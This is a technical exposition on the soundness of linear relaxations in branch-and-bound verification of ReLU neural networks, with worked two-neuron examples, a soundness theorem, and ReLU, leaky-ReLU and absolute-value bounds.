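# Soundness of linear relaxations in branch-and-bound verification of neural networks

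## The verification problem and the branch-and-bound search

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to decide whether a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and looks for either a proof that the property holds or an input that breaks it. In an early example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proved, among other things, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

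Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine a fast method for computing linear bounds on a network's output with branch and bound, a search that divides the problem into cases and discards each case once a bound settles it. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Because the search never returns to a discarded case, a proof found this way depends on the bounds being correct.

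### The network, the input region and the margin

A feed-forward ReLU network passes its input x through a sequence of layers. Layer k multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ and adds a bias vector b⁽ᵏ⁾. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each entry:

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, h⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾), h⁽⁰⁾ = x.

Each entry of z⁽ᵏ⁾ in a hidden layer is the pre-activation value of one neuron. A neuron with a positive pre-activation value is on and passes the value through unchanged. With a negative value it is off and outputs zero. (At exactly zero both descriptions fit.)

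A verification query adds two things to the network. The input region is the set of inputs for which the property must hold, usually a box around one input. The margin f(x) is a single number computed from the network's output that is positive exactly when the property holds at x. The question is then:

Is f(x) > 0 for every x in the input region?

An input in the region with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. A counterexample exists exactly when the minimum of f over the region is zero or less.

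A property made up of several linear inequalities can still be reduced to one number. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* by adding layers to the network. If the property is a single linear inequality on the outputs y, say c·y > b, an extra layer computes the margin c·y − b. For several inequalities, the margin is the smallest of the individual margins if all must hold, or the largest if any one is enough. Linear and ReLU layers can compute both the minimum and the maximum, so the margin is the output of a slightly deeper ReLU network.

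The standard practical case is local robustness of an image classifier. The network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest. For an image x₀ that it correctly classifies as label t, the input region contains every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x₀. The margin is the score of t minus the highest score among the other labels. If the margin is positive throughout the region, the network classifies every image in the region as t. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the region is a box in 3,072 dimensions, and a common choice of ε is 2/255, two steps on the usual 256-level scale. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that are proved robust. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition report has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at that ε.

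Attacking the classifier, for example by following gradients towards a misclassified image, takes much less computation than verifying it, but a failed attack does not prove robustness. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) determined whether a handwritten-digit classifier was robust on each test image at ε = 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The true error rate under such changes was 48.98%, but a strong gradient attack had found only 39.22%, so nearly a tenth of the test images had survived the attack without being robust.

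The description above treats the network as a function on the real numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) notes that solvers often do the same, although deployed networks normally run in finite-precision arithmetic.

### An example with two neurons

The following margin has one input and two neurons, which makes it easy to check by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, for x from −1 to 1.

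The neuron inputs are z1 = x and z2 = x − 0.5. They change sign at x = 0 and x = 0.5, which cuts the input region into three pieces.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | off | off | 0.1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | on | off | x + 0.1 |
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | on | on | x − (x − 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.6 |

The margin starts at 0.1, rises to 0.6 and stays there. Its true minimum is 0.1, so the property holds, but a lower bound 0.1 or more below the true minimum would not prove it.

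### Why exact answers are expensive

Within each row of the table, the margin is a linear function of x. The same is true of any ReLU network once every neuron is fixed as on or off. Finding the minimum margin for one such on/off pattern is a linear program (minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities). Computers solve linear programs efficiently, but the number of patterns makes the full problem difficult.

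A verifier can rule out many activation patterns early. For each neuron, it computes a pre-activation interval [l, u] that bounds the value entering the ReLU. A neuron with l ≥ 0 is on for the whole input region and one with u ≤ 0 is off, so neither needs a case distinction. A neuron whose interval contains both negative and positive values is unstable, and n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. In the example, the intervals are [−1, 1] for z1 and [−1.5, 0.5] for z2, so both neurons are unstable and there are up to four patterns. The table has only three rows because the fourth pattern, with the first neuron off and the second on, would require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5.

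Even a cleverer method probably can't avoid the doubling altogether in the worst case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of them. Katz and colleagues were the first to claim this, but their proof had gaps. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer, one output and a box of inputs.

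Their construction starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or negated variables, and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause contains at least one true entry. Give each of the n variables an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. Rearranged as a margin, the network is

f(x) = n/2 − Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| + Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ(x)),

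where sⱼ adds up xᵢ for each plain variable in clause j and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. Two ReLUs make each absolute value. Since |xᵢ − ½| is at most ½, and equals ½ only at 0 and 1, the first two terms together are never negative and vanish only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. At such inputs the last sum vanishes only when every clause has a true entry. So f reaches zero precisely at the satisfying assignments, and a verifier that could always settle this query quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly too.

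*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete even for feed-forward ReLU networks of width four, if their depth is not bounded. But Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed limit on the number of ReLUs, because the number of activation patterns is then bounded and each can be checked with a linear program.

In practice, verification time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, at ε = 0.1. The first, trained to optimise a provable bound, had about 121 unstable neurons per image on average, and verification took 3.5 seconds. The second, trained on adversarial examples, had about 546, and verification took 136 seconds. Part of the gap arose because the verifier could rule out more wrong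 labels in advance for the first network. Even 121 unstable neurons allow about 2.7 × 10³⁶ patterns, but good bounds made nearly all of the enumeration unnecessary, and the solver explored an average of fewer than two nodes of its search tree per image.

### The branch-and-bound loop

A node in the search tree is one case: the input region together with the splits assumed so far. The search begins with a single node, the whole region with no splits, and keeps a list of nodes it has yet to settle. It then repeats these steps:

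1. Take a node from the list and compute a lower bound on f over it.
2. If the bound is positive, prune the node, meaning discard it. Prune it also if no input satisfies its splits.
3. Otherwise evaluate the network at one or more actual inputs. If f is zero or negative at any of them, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If the node is still open, split it into two smaller nodes that together cover it, and add both to the list.

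When the list is empty, the answer is "verified".

The lower bound in step 1 usually comes from a linear relaxation, a set of linear inequalities satisfied by every value the network can take and usually by others too. If the bound is negative, the node may contain a counterexample, or the relaxation may just be loose. To distinguish these possibilities, the search splits the node into smaller cases, which allow tighter relaxations.

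Step 3 can reuse work from step 1. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) compute a lower bound that is linear in the input, so its minimum over a box lies at a corner. They find this corner by raising each coordinate with a negative coefficient as far as the box allows and lowering the rest, then run the network on it. If the output is zero or less, the corner is a real counterexample. It can violate the node's splits, because any input in the region is allowed.

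The general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues computes the minimum by narrowing the gap between the best upper and lower bounds found so far. A yes-or-no query doesn't require computing the minimum, so the search can start with the upper bound set to zero and prune every node whose lower bound is above zero. The order in which it visits nodes can determine how soon it finds a counterexample. When the property holds, the order matters much less because the search must eliminate every branch anyway.

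The competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain baseline, attacks the network, computes bounds for the undivided region and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, so most counterexamples turned up without any search tree. It produced only 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The tools also differed in hardware and in how they computed bounds, so not all of that gap comes from branching.

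### Splitting neurons or splitting the input region

Step 4 has two common forms. A neuron split constrains the input of an unstable neuron to be at least zero in one child node and at most zero in the other, which makes the neuron linear in both. An input split divides the range of one coordinate of the box, typically in half.

The difference between input splits and neuron splits is hard to see in the two-neuron example because there is only one input. Splitting on z1 cuts the region at x = 0, and splitting on z2 cuts it at x = 0.5. With more inputs, an input split always leaves two boxes, while splitting on a first-layer neuron cuts along a plane that is usually slanted. Splitting on a neuron in a deeper layer can cut along a bent surface.

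Bunel and colleagues point out that input splits are simple to implement and never produce an empty node. A smaller box also makes it easy to tighten the pre-activation intervals in every layer, whereas a neuron split may not tighten those in the layers before the neuron. Input splitting works well for ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, but badly for images. Halving each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 region once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and a cut along one pixel hardly changes anything.

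Neuron splitting also limits the search depth to the number of unstable neurons. Once all of them have been split, a node is an ordinary linear program whose minimum can be computed exactly. Input splitting has no such fixed limit, because a neuron can remain unstable in a very small box. Tools therefore use both. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA, another entrant, splits both at the same time.

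The choice of which neuron or input coordinate to split strongly affects running time. One method of Bunel and colleagues tries every input coordinate, quickly estimates the bounds of the two halves, and picks the coordinate whose worse half has the best bound. Another scores each unstable neuron by an estimate of how much splitting it would raise the bound. A poor choice makes the tree bigger but can't change whether the answer is correct, provided the children still cover their parent.

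### Sound, complete, "sat" and "unsat"

A verifier is sound if it outputs "verified" only when no counterexample exists, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. These properties are separate, because a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound but would settle none of them.

A verifier can also be right nearly always and still be unsound. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and numerical optimisation, then reports that the property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. The real range may be wider, and the tool's own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Of these answers, 204 counted as correct.

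A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete one. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 queries overall, and on 14.33% of the queries for the hardest of the six networks. Timeouts are less serious than unsound "verified" results because they leave the user without an answer rather than with a false one.

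Competition results use different terms, which are easy to misread as their opposites. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that a verifier searches for an input that meets the input conditions and violates the property. The query file therefore describes a counterexample. For example, Roy and colleagues print a small query that fixes the inputs at zero and asserts that output Y0 is at most output Y1. This is the query one would write to prove that Y0 is larger than Y1. "Unsat", for unsatisfiable, means that no input fits the description, so the property is verified. "Sat" means that the tool found a counterexample.

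Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, observe that branch and bound is sound as long as the bounding method is sound on every node. Completeness requires more, because a fast bounding method may fail to detect that a node is empty. In the example, no input turns the first neuron off and the second on. Fixing the neurons that way makes the margin 0.6 − x, and a method that then ignores the splits and minimises over the whole range from −1 to 1 gets −0.4. This lower bound is valid for the empty node, but it isn't positive, and there is no neuron left to split. Xu and colleagues handle such cases with a linear programming solver, which can detect that the splits contradict each other.

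## Why pruning is safe only with sound bounds

When a branch-and-bound verifier returns "verified", it has combined many small proofs, one for each leaf (a node that the search has not split) of its search tree. A short theorem gives the conditions under which these proofs add up to a proof for the whole input region. Papers tend to pass over it quickly. Xu and colleagues call it straightforward, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which describes the bounding method behind α,β-CROWN, calls soundness "trivial". The proof is easy, but the theorem's conditions must hold at every node, and the searches in *Beta-CROWN* averaged up to half a million branches per query.

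### The theorem and its proof

For a node N, let S(N) be the set of inputs in the region that satisfy N's splits. The root has no splits, so S(root) is the whole input region. Suppose the search has ended and the verifier has pruned every leaf. Suppose also that:

1. Whenever the search splits a node, every input in the parent belongs to at least one child.
2. Whenever the verifier prunes a leaf N by its bound, that bound is a positive number L with L ≤ f(x) for every x in S(N).
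3. Whenever the verifier prunes a leaf N as empty, S(N) really contains no input.

Then f(x) > 0 for every x in the input region.

The proof shows by induction, from the leaves up, that f is positive on all of S(N) for every node N. If N is a leaf that the verifier pruned by its bound, condition 2 gives f(x) ≥ L > 0 for every x in S(N). If N is a leaf that it pruned as empty, there is nothing to prove. If N was split and both children satisfy the claim, then any input x in S(N) lies in one of the children by condition 1, so f(x) > 0. Since the tree is finite, the claim holds at the root, which proves the theorem.

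If the verifier answers "verified" but a counterexample exists, the error can be traced to a particular split or leaf. The counterexample lies in the root region, so we can follow it from parent to child until either a split leaves it out of both children or it reaches a leaf that the verifier should not have pruned.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) has a separate proof rule for each condition. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) lists only two requirements: the bounding program must be sound, and the leaves must cover all the cases. These are enough if the bounding program also handles empty nodes correctly.

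Some tools merge conditions 2 and 3. They add the constraint f ≤ 0 to the relaxation and check whether any solution remains, instead of computing a bound. If none does, the node contains no counterexample, although it may still contain many inputs. The proof still works because it only requires that each leaf contain no counterexamples.

### Overlaps and gaps between children

Bunel et al. and Gokavarapu both define a split as a division into disjoint parts, but their neuron splits put z ≤ 0 in one child and z ≥ 0 in the other, so an input with z = 0 belongs to both children. This overlap is harmless because the proof never uses disjointness. Its only effect is that the verifier proves the property twice at those inputs.

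A gap between the children would be much worse. If a program split on z < 0 and z > 0 instead, neither child would cover z = 0, which in deeper layers can hold over a large part of the region. For example, if a second-layer neuron has input z = ReLU(x), with x from −1 to 1, then z = 0 for every x ≤ 0, so half of the region would belong to neither child.

When a verifier splits an input box in two, it can easily ensure that the child boxes cover the parent. It can compute one midpoint and use it as the upper limit of one child and the lower limit of the other, so the boxes still meet even if rounding moves the midpoint slightly. Other kinds of region need more care. *FocusBranch* (2026) considers images in which an attacker may change a limited number of pixels, and proves in separate lemmas that the child regions together equal their parent and that the parent is safe if all its children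 are.

### How one bad leaf produces a false "verified"

To see each condition fail, change one weight in the two-neuron example so that the property no longer holds:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, for x from −1 to 1.

The margin is now 1.6 − 2x when both neurons are on, so every x from 0.8 to 1 is a counterexample. Splitting on both neurons gives three leaves that contain inputs. The last column of the table gives a simple sound bound, computed by taking each neuron's worst value separately.

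| Leaf | True minimum of f | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

On the last leaf the first neuron contributes at least 0.5 and the second subtracts at most 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which gives 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.1 = −0.9. A correct verifier can't prune this leaf. Any of the following errors would remove it:

- The program creates the leaf but never adds it to the list, which violates condition 1.
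- The program uses 0.1 instead of 0.5 as the upper limit of x − 0.5. Its bound becomes 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is positive but above the true minimum, so condition 2 fails.
- A sign error turns x ≥ 0.5 into x ≤ −0.5. Together with x ≥ 0 this looks contradictory, and the program prunes the leaf as empty, against condition 3.

In each case the program then correctly prunes the other two leaves and returns "verified", although f(1) = −0.4. The search never revisits a pruned node, so it would not detect the mistake.

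In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced such errors into real verifiers. They trained small networks with planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, then ran modified copies of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another branch-and-bound verifier, on four of these networks. One modification shrank the input box and the pre-activation intervals by a chosen fraction, and the other discarded a random share of the new nodes in every round. Both led to false "verified" answers, but only when the errors were large. Depending on the network and the tool, the first false answer appeared when the modification shrank the box and intervals by 26% to 50%, or when it discarded 38% to 45% of new nodes.

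These thresholds are surprisingly high. The planted counterexamples lie in the outermost 2% of the box in every coordinate, so shrinking the box by a few percent excludes them, but the tools probably still could not verify the rest of the box within the 100-second limit. On comparable instances without a planted counterexample, the unmodified tools verified only 35% when they used input splits. Loose bounds elsewhere in the tree can thus hide an unsound bound, and a verifier may pass many tests before a better relaxation or a faster computer exposes the mistake. The thresholds for discarded nodes are probably high for a simpler reason. Discarding half of all new nodes leaves one child per split on average, so the tree stops growing even if the bounds prove nothing.

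### Loose bounds cost time, unsound bounds cost correctness

A sound bound may be any distance below the true minimum. In the table above, −0.9 is a poor estimate of the true minimum, −0.4, but it can't cause a wrong answer. When a bound is too low, the search splits a node it could have pruned, and at worst runs out of time and answers "unknown". A bound above the true minimum may cause the search to discard a counterexample, so the answer isn't a proof even if it happens to be right.

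Minimising a function over a larger set always gives a lower bound on its minimum over the original set (lecture notes, Queen Mary University of London). Linear relaxations use this principle. A bound that ignores a node's splits is valid for the same reason, as is a parent's bound reused for a child.

This leaves designers free to give up tightness for speed. The bounds of Xu and colleagues enforce the splits less fully than a linear program would, but a graphics processor can compute hundreds of them at once. On their hardest queries for one CIFAR-10 network, the search went through 96,755 branches on average and took 634 seconds. A search that used the same rule for choosing neurons but solved linear programs went through 1,843 branches and took 2,875 seconds. (The branch counts exaggerate the difference in tightness, because the slower search hit the one-hour limit on 35% of the queries.)

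The two possible answers also differ in how a user can check them. A user can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier that does this before reporting a counterexample, as in step 3 of the loop, can't report a false one even if its relaxation is unsound, because it uses the relaxation only to choose where to look for one.

A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but a claimed proof can't, and a failed attack doesn't confirm the proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes that one leaf with a real counterexample settles the query, whereas a proof requires that no leaf contain one.

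Comparing verifiers can reveal an error only when they disagree. When one verifier claims a proof and another reports a counterexample, *DelBugV* (2023), a method for debugging verifiers, evaluates the network on that counterexample. If the counterexample violates the property, the verifier that claimed the proof is wrong; otherwise, the verifier that reported the counterexample is wrong. But if one tool claims a proof and the others time out, there is no counterexample to check. Zhou and colleagues observe that competition benchmarks contain many such instances, and at least one batch of proofs that no other tool contradicted in the 2023 competition later turned out to be unsound.

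### Which parts of a verifier must be right

The theorem separates the parts of a verifier that a "verified" answer depends on from the parts that only affect how long it takes.

| Part | What soundness requires of it |
|---|---|
| Relaxation and pre-activation intervals | They include every value the network takes on the node |
| Splitting and the list of open nodes | No input of the parent is missing from both children |
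| Emptiness test | It never rejects a node that contains an input |
| Comparison with zero | It prunes only if the bound is strictly positive |
| Choice of neuron or coordinate to split | Nothing |
| Order of search | Nothing |
| Slopes and multipliers | They stay within their permitted ranges |

The emptiness test may err in one direction: missing an empty node threatens completeness, as the previous section showed, but not soundness.

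The comparison with zero is easy to get wrong because papers define the property differently. Xu and colleagues verify f ≥ 0, for which a lower bound of exactly zero is enough, but proving f > 0 requires a positive bound. *Beta-CROWN* makes a small mistake in its background section, which infers a strictly positive minimum from a lower bound of zero or more, although its description of the search correctly requires a bound greater than zero. The difference would hardly matter on most networks, but the margin built from a 3-SAT formula in the previous section is never negative and equals zero exactly at the satisfying assignments. A verifier that pruned at zero could report every such query as verified, including those with counterexamples.

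The choice of which neuron to split affects only the size of the tree, but the effect can be very large. Even the original two-neuron example, with weight 1 instead of 3, shows a difference. With the simple bounds used above, the root has a bound of −0.4. Splitting on the second neuron gives two leaves with bounds of 0.1, which completes the proof. Splitting on the first neuron leaves the half from 0 to 1 with a bound of −0.4, so the search needs another split.

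*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares two versions of its rule for choosing neurons on a deep CIFAR-10 network. The version that used coefficients from the linear bounds averaged 8 branches and 7 seconds, while the version that used ordinary gradients of the network averaged 310,939 branches and 212 seconds. Even the better version had bad cases. On a wide network, its average tree was larger than that of the older rule by Bunel and colleagues, although its median was slightly smaller.

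The order in which nodes are explored also doesn't affect soundness. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) first explores nodes that seem likely to contain a counterexample, using a method similar to Monte Carlo tree search that balances promising branches against less explored ones. A bad guess doesn't remove any node from the list of those left to check.

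The verifier can tighten a bound by adjusting its slopes and multipliers. A slope sets the line that bounds an unstable ReLU from below, and a multiplier brings a split constraint into the bound. Wang and colleagues show that any slope from 0 to 1 and any non-negative multiplier gives a sound bound. They improve these values with a few steps of gradient ascent and can stop at any point, because the bound is sound even if the values aren't the best ones. Values outside these ranges can make the bound unsound. With a slope of 1.2, for instance, the line would equal 1.2 at z = 1, which is above ReLU(1) = 1.

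### Bounds from an unfinished search

If a search runs out of time, the smallest bound among its current leaves is still a valid lower bound on the margin over the whole region, provided every leaf's bound is sound. The bounds don't have to be positive. Every input in the region lies in at least one leaf, so its margin is at least that leaf's bound, and therefore at least the smallest bound. An empty leaf contains no inputs, so its bound is +∞ by convention and doesn't affect the minimum.

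For the example with weight 3, the simple bounds develop as follows:

| Current leaves | Their bounds | Bound for the whole region |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| [−1, 0] and [0, 1] | 0.1 and −1.4 | −1.4 |
| [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] | 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9 | −0.9 |

The true minimum is −0.4, and all three numbers in the last column lie below it. The first split doesn't improve the overall bound, because one child's bound is no better than the root's. If the search stops after the second split, it hasn't settled whether f is positive, but it has proved that f never falls below −0.9. Running the network at x = 1 gives −0.4, so the true minimum must lie between −0.9 and −0.4.

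When a program takes the smallest bound over the leaves, it must include those it has not yet examined, or the result could be too high. An unexamined child without its own bound can use its parent's.

*Branch and Bound Methods* (Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani, 2003), a set of lecture notes on general optimisation, shows how sound bounds improve during a search on a five-variable problem from control theory. The search pruned nothing for about the first 100 iterations. After about 1,000, it had pruned 82% of the volume, and its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differed by 0.0155. It took roughly another thousand iterations to locate the minimum, −0.148, to within 0.001. The user could have stopped at any point with a valid range for the minimum. The notes suggest splitting the leaf with the smallest lower bound next, since the overall lower bound can't rise until that leaf's bound does.

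Wang and colleagues stop their complete verifier early to use it as a stronger incomplete verifier. For one digit classifier and 200 test images, a single pass of CROWN, an earlier bound-propagation method, proved 1.0% of the images robust. Their search proved 70.5% robust, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. Attacks had shown that no sound method could exceed 76.5%. Some of the gain came from optimising slopes and multipliers rather than from branching.

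## Linear bounds for a single activation

Computing a node's bound starts with its individual neurons. The weights and biases of a network are already linear, so a verifier only has to relax the activation functions. For each neuron it chooses two straight lines, one that never rises above the activation function and one that never falls below it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, the paper that introduced CROWN, state the requirement for any activation function σ. If the neuron's pre-activation interval is [l, u], the lower line h_L and the upper line h_U must satisfy

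h_L(z) ≤ σ(z) ≤ h_U(z) for every z from l to u.

The lines may cross the function outside the interval, and usually do. The derivations below take the interval as given. For deeper layers, a verifier computes it with the same methods it uses to bound the output.

### The ReLU lines and their proof

If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z on the whole interval, and both lines are z. If u ≤ 0, both lines are 0. The relaxation is exact in these two stable cases.

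An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, so its ReLU bends inside the interval and no single line can match it. The standard bounds are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). When z ≤ 0, ReLU(z) is 0 and the line is at least 0, because z ≥ l. When z ≥ 0, ReLU(z) is z, and subtracting it from the line gives

u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l).

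This is never negative, since −l is positive and z is at most u.

The lower line αz is sound for positive z only if αz ≤ z, which means α ≤ 1, and for negative z only if αz ≤ 0, which means α ≥ 0. An unstable interval contains values of both signs, so it requires 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. With α = −0.2, for example, the line equals 0.2 at z = −1, where ReLU is 0. A line steeper than 1 can be sound if the verifier also shifts it down, but then the line z lies above it on the whole interval, so there is no reason to use it.

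In the two-neuron example, the second neuron has z2 = x − 0.5 and the interval [−1.5, 0.5]. Its upper line is 0.5(z2 + 1.5)/2, so

ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.25(x + 1).

The line and the neuron's output are equal at x = −1 and x = 1. They differ most at x = 0.5, where the line gives 0.375 and the neuron outputs 0.

The largest gap is always at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). It depends on both the interval's width and how evenly the interval straddles zero. Li and colleagues compare the intervals [−2, 18] and [−4, 4], whose upper lines are 0.9z + 1.8 and 0.5z + 2. The narrower interval has the larger maximum gap, 2 compared with 1.8.

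Within this range, the choice of α affects only tightness. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is ½(1 − α)u² + ½αl², which is linear in α and so is smallest at one end of the range. Zhang and colleagues therefore set α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used α = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. On one digit classifier and one CIFAR-10 network, the certified perturbations were 19% to 26% larger on average with the new rule, but computing them took about twice as long.

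Area is only a rough guide, though. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, point out that for each of these slopes, no other sound line is higher throughout the interval. They also observe that tighter lines at the neurons can loosen the output bound. Newer verifiers adjust α for each query instead of using a fixed rule.

### Two lines or a triangle

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, keeps both of the extreme lower lines. Writing y for the neuron's output, the constraints are

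y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), often called the Planet relaxation after Ehlers's verifier. It is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU graph, because all three corners lie on the graph and any convex region that contains them must contain the whole triangle. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes the constraints as the convex hull of the activation.

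Bunel and colleagues derive the same triangle from an exact description of the neuron. They add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and require y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Setting δ = 0 forces y = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces y = z. The relaxation allows δ to take any value between 0 and 1. As δ grows, uδ rises and z − l(1 − δ) falls, so y reaches its maximum where the two are equal, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value into uδ gives the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l).

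The relaxation with a single lower line encloses a larger region than the triangle. On the interval [−1.5, 0.5], the triangle has an area of 0.375. The single-line region has an area of 0.5 if the lower line is 0, and 1.5 if it is z.

Many verifiers accept this loss because the single line takes much less computation. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) allows only one lower constraint per neuron because a second could make the number of constraints grow very quickly from layer to layer. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) adds that the two-line form gives bounds in closed form, whereas the triangle requires an iterative solver.

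Lyu and colleagues measured the difference on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. CROWN certified an average ε of 0.0261. Linear programming with both lower lines raised this to 0.0278 but took 446 seconds per image. Optimising single lines gave 0.0276 in about 10 seconds. Optimising the line works well because αz is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower constraints, with weight α on z and 1 − α on 0. A well-chosen α can therefore recover much of the triangle's tightness.

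### What a wrong interval does

The proofs above assume l ≤ z ≤ u. If z takes values outside this interval, the lines may no longer bound the neuron, even if the program computes them correctly.

Take the margin from the previous section that has weight 3 on the second neuron:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, for x from −1 to 1.

With the correct interval for z2, and the line 0 below the first neuron, the verifier gets

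g(x) ≥ 0 − 3·0.25(x + 1) + 0.1 = −0.65 − 0.75x.

The minimum of the right-hand side is −1.4, at x = 1, so the verifier can't prune.

Now suppose a programming error sets the upper limit of z2 to 0 instead of 0.5. The verifier then treats the second neuron as off and replaces its output with 0. The lower bound for g becomes 0 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, so the verifier prunes the root and reports "verified", although g(1) = −0.4. The lines it used are correct for the interval [−1.5, 0], so a test of the line formulas alone would not catch the error.

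A smaller error may not matter until deeper in the tree. If the upper limit is 0.1, the upper line is 0.0625(x + 1), which is 0.125 at x = 1, where the neuron outputs 0.5. The root's bound is then −0.275, which is unsound because it is above the true minimum of −0.4, but the search continues because the bound is negative. After splitting both neurons, the verifier reaches the leaf from 0.5 to 1, where the same wrong limit gives the false bound of 0.3 from the previous section.

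An interval that is too wide does not break soundness, because lines that hold on a wider interval also hold on the true one it contains. It does loosen the bounds. With [−2, 1] instead of [−1.5, 0.5], the upper line is (z + 2)/3, and the gap at z = 0 grows from 0.375 to about 0.67. Lu and Kumar note that verifiers mainly use rough estimates for the hidden layers, where there are many intervals to compute, and tighter bounds for the final output, which determines whether to prune.

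Some verifiers deliberately use intervals that leave out values the network can take. Ehlers tightens each interval with linear programs that also include the description of a counterexample, so the interval need only contain values that a counterexample could produce. Such intervals are enough to rule out counterexamples, but they would be wrong in a calculation meant to bound the margin over all inputs.

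### Absolute value, sigmoid and tanh

A convex function, one that curves upwards, lies below the chord that joins its endpoints and above each of its tangents. For a concave function, which curves downwards, both relations are reversed. ReLU is convex, so its upper line is the chord, and the lines αz touch it from below at the corner.

The leaky ReLU works almost the same way, but it outputs γz instead of 0 for negative inputs, where γ is a small positive number. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) gives a triangle whose lower lines are γz and z and whose upper line is the chord from (l, γl) to (u, u).

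For the absolute value on an interval [l, u] around zero, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) uses the line αz, with any α from −1 to 1, as the lower bound and the constant max(−l, u) as the upper bound. The constant is sound, but the chord between the endpoints is tighter unless −l = u. On [−1.5, 0.5], the constant is 1.5, while the chord 0.75 − 0.5z falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

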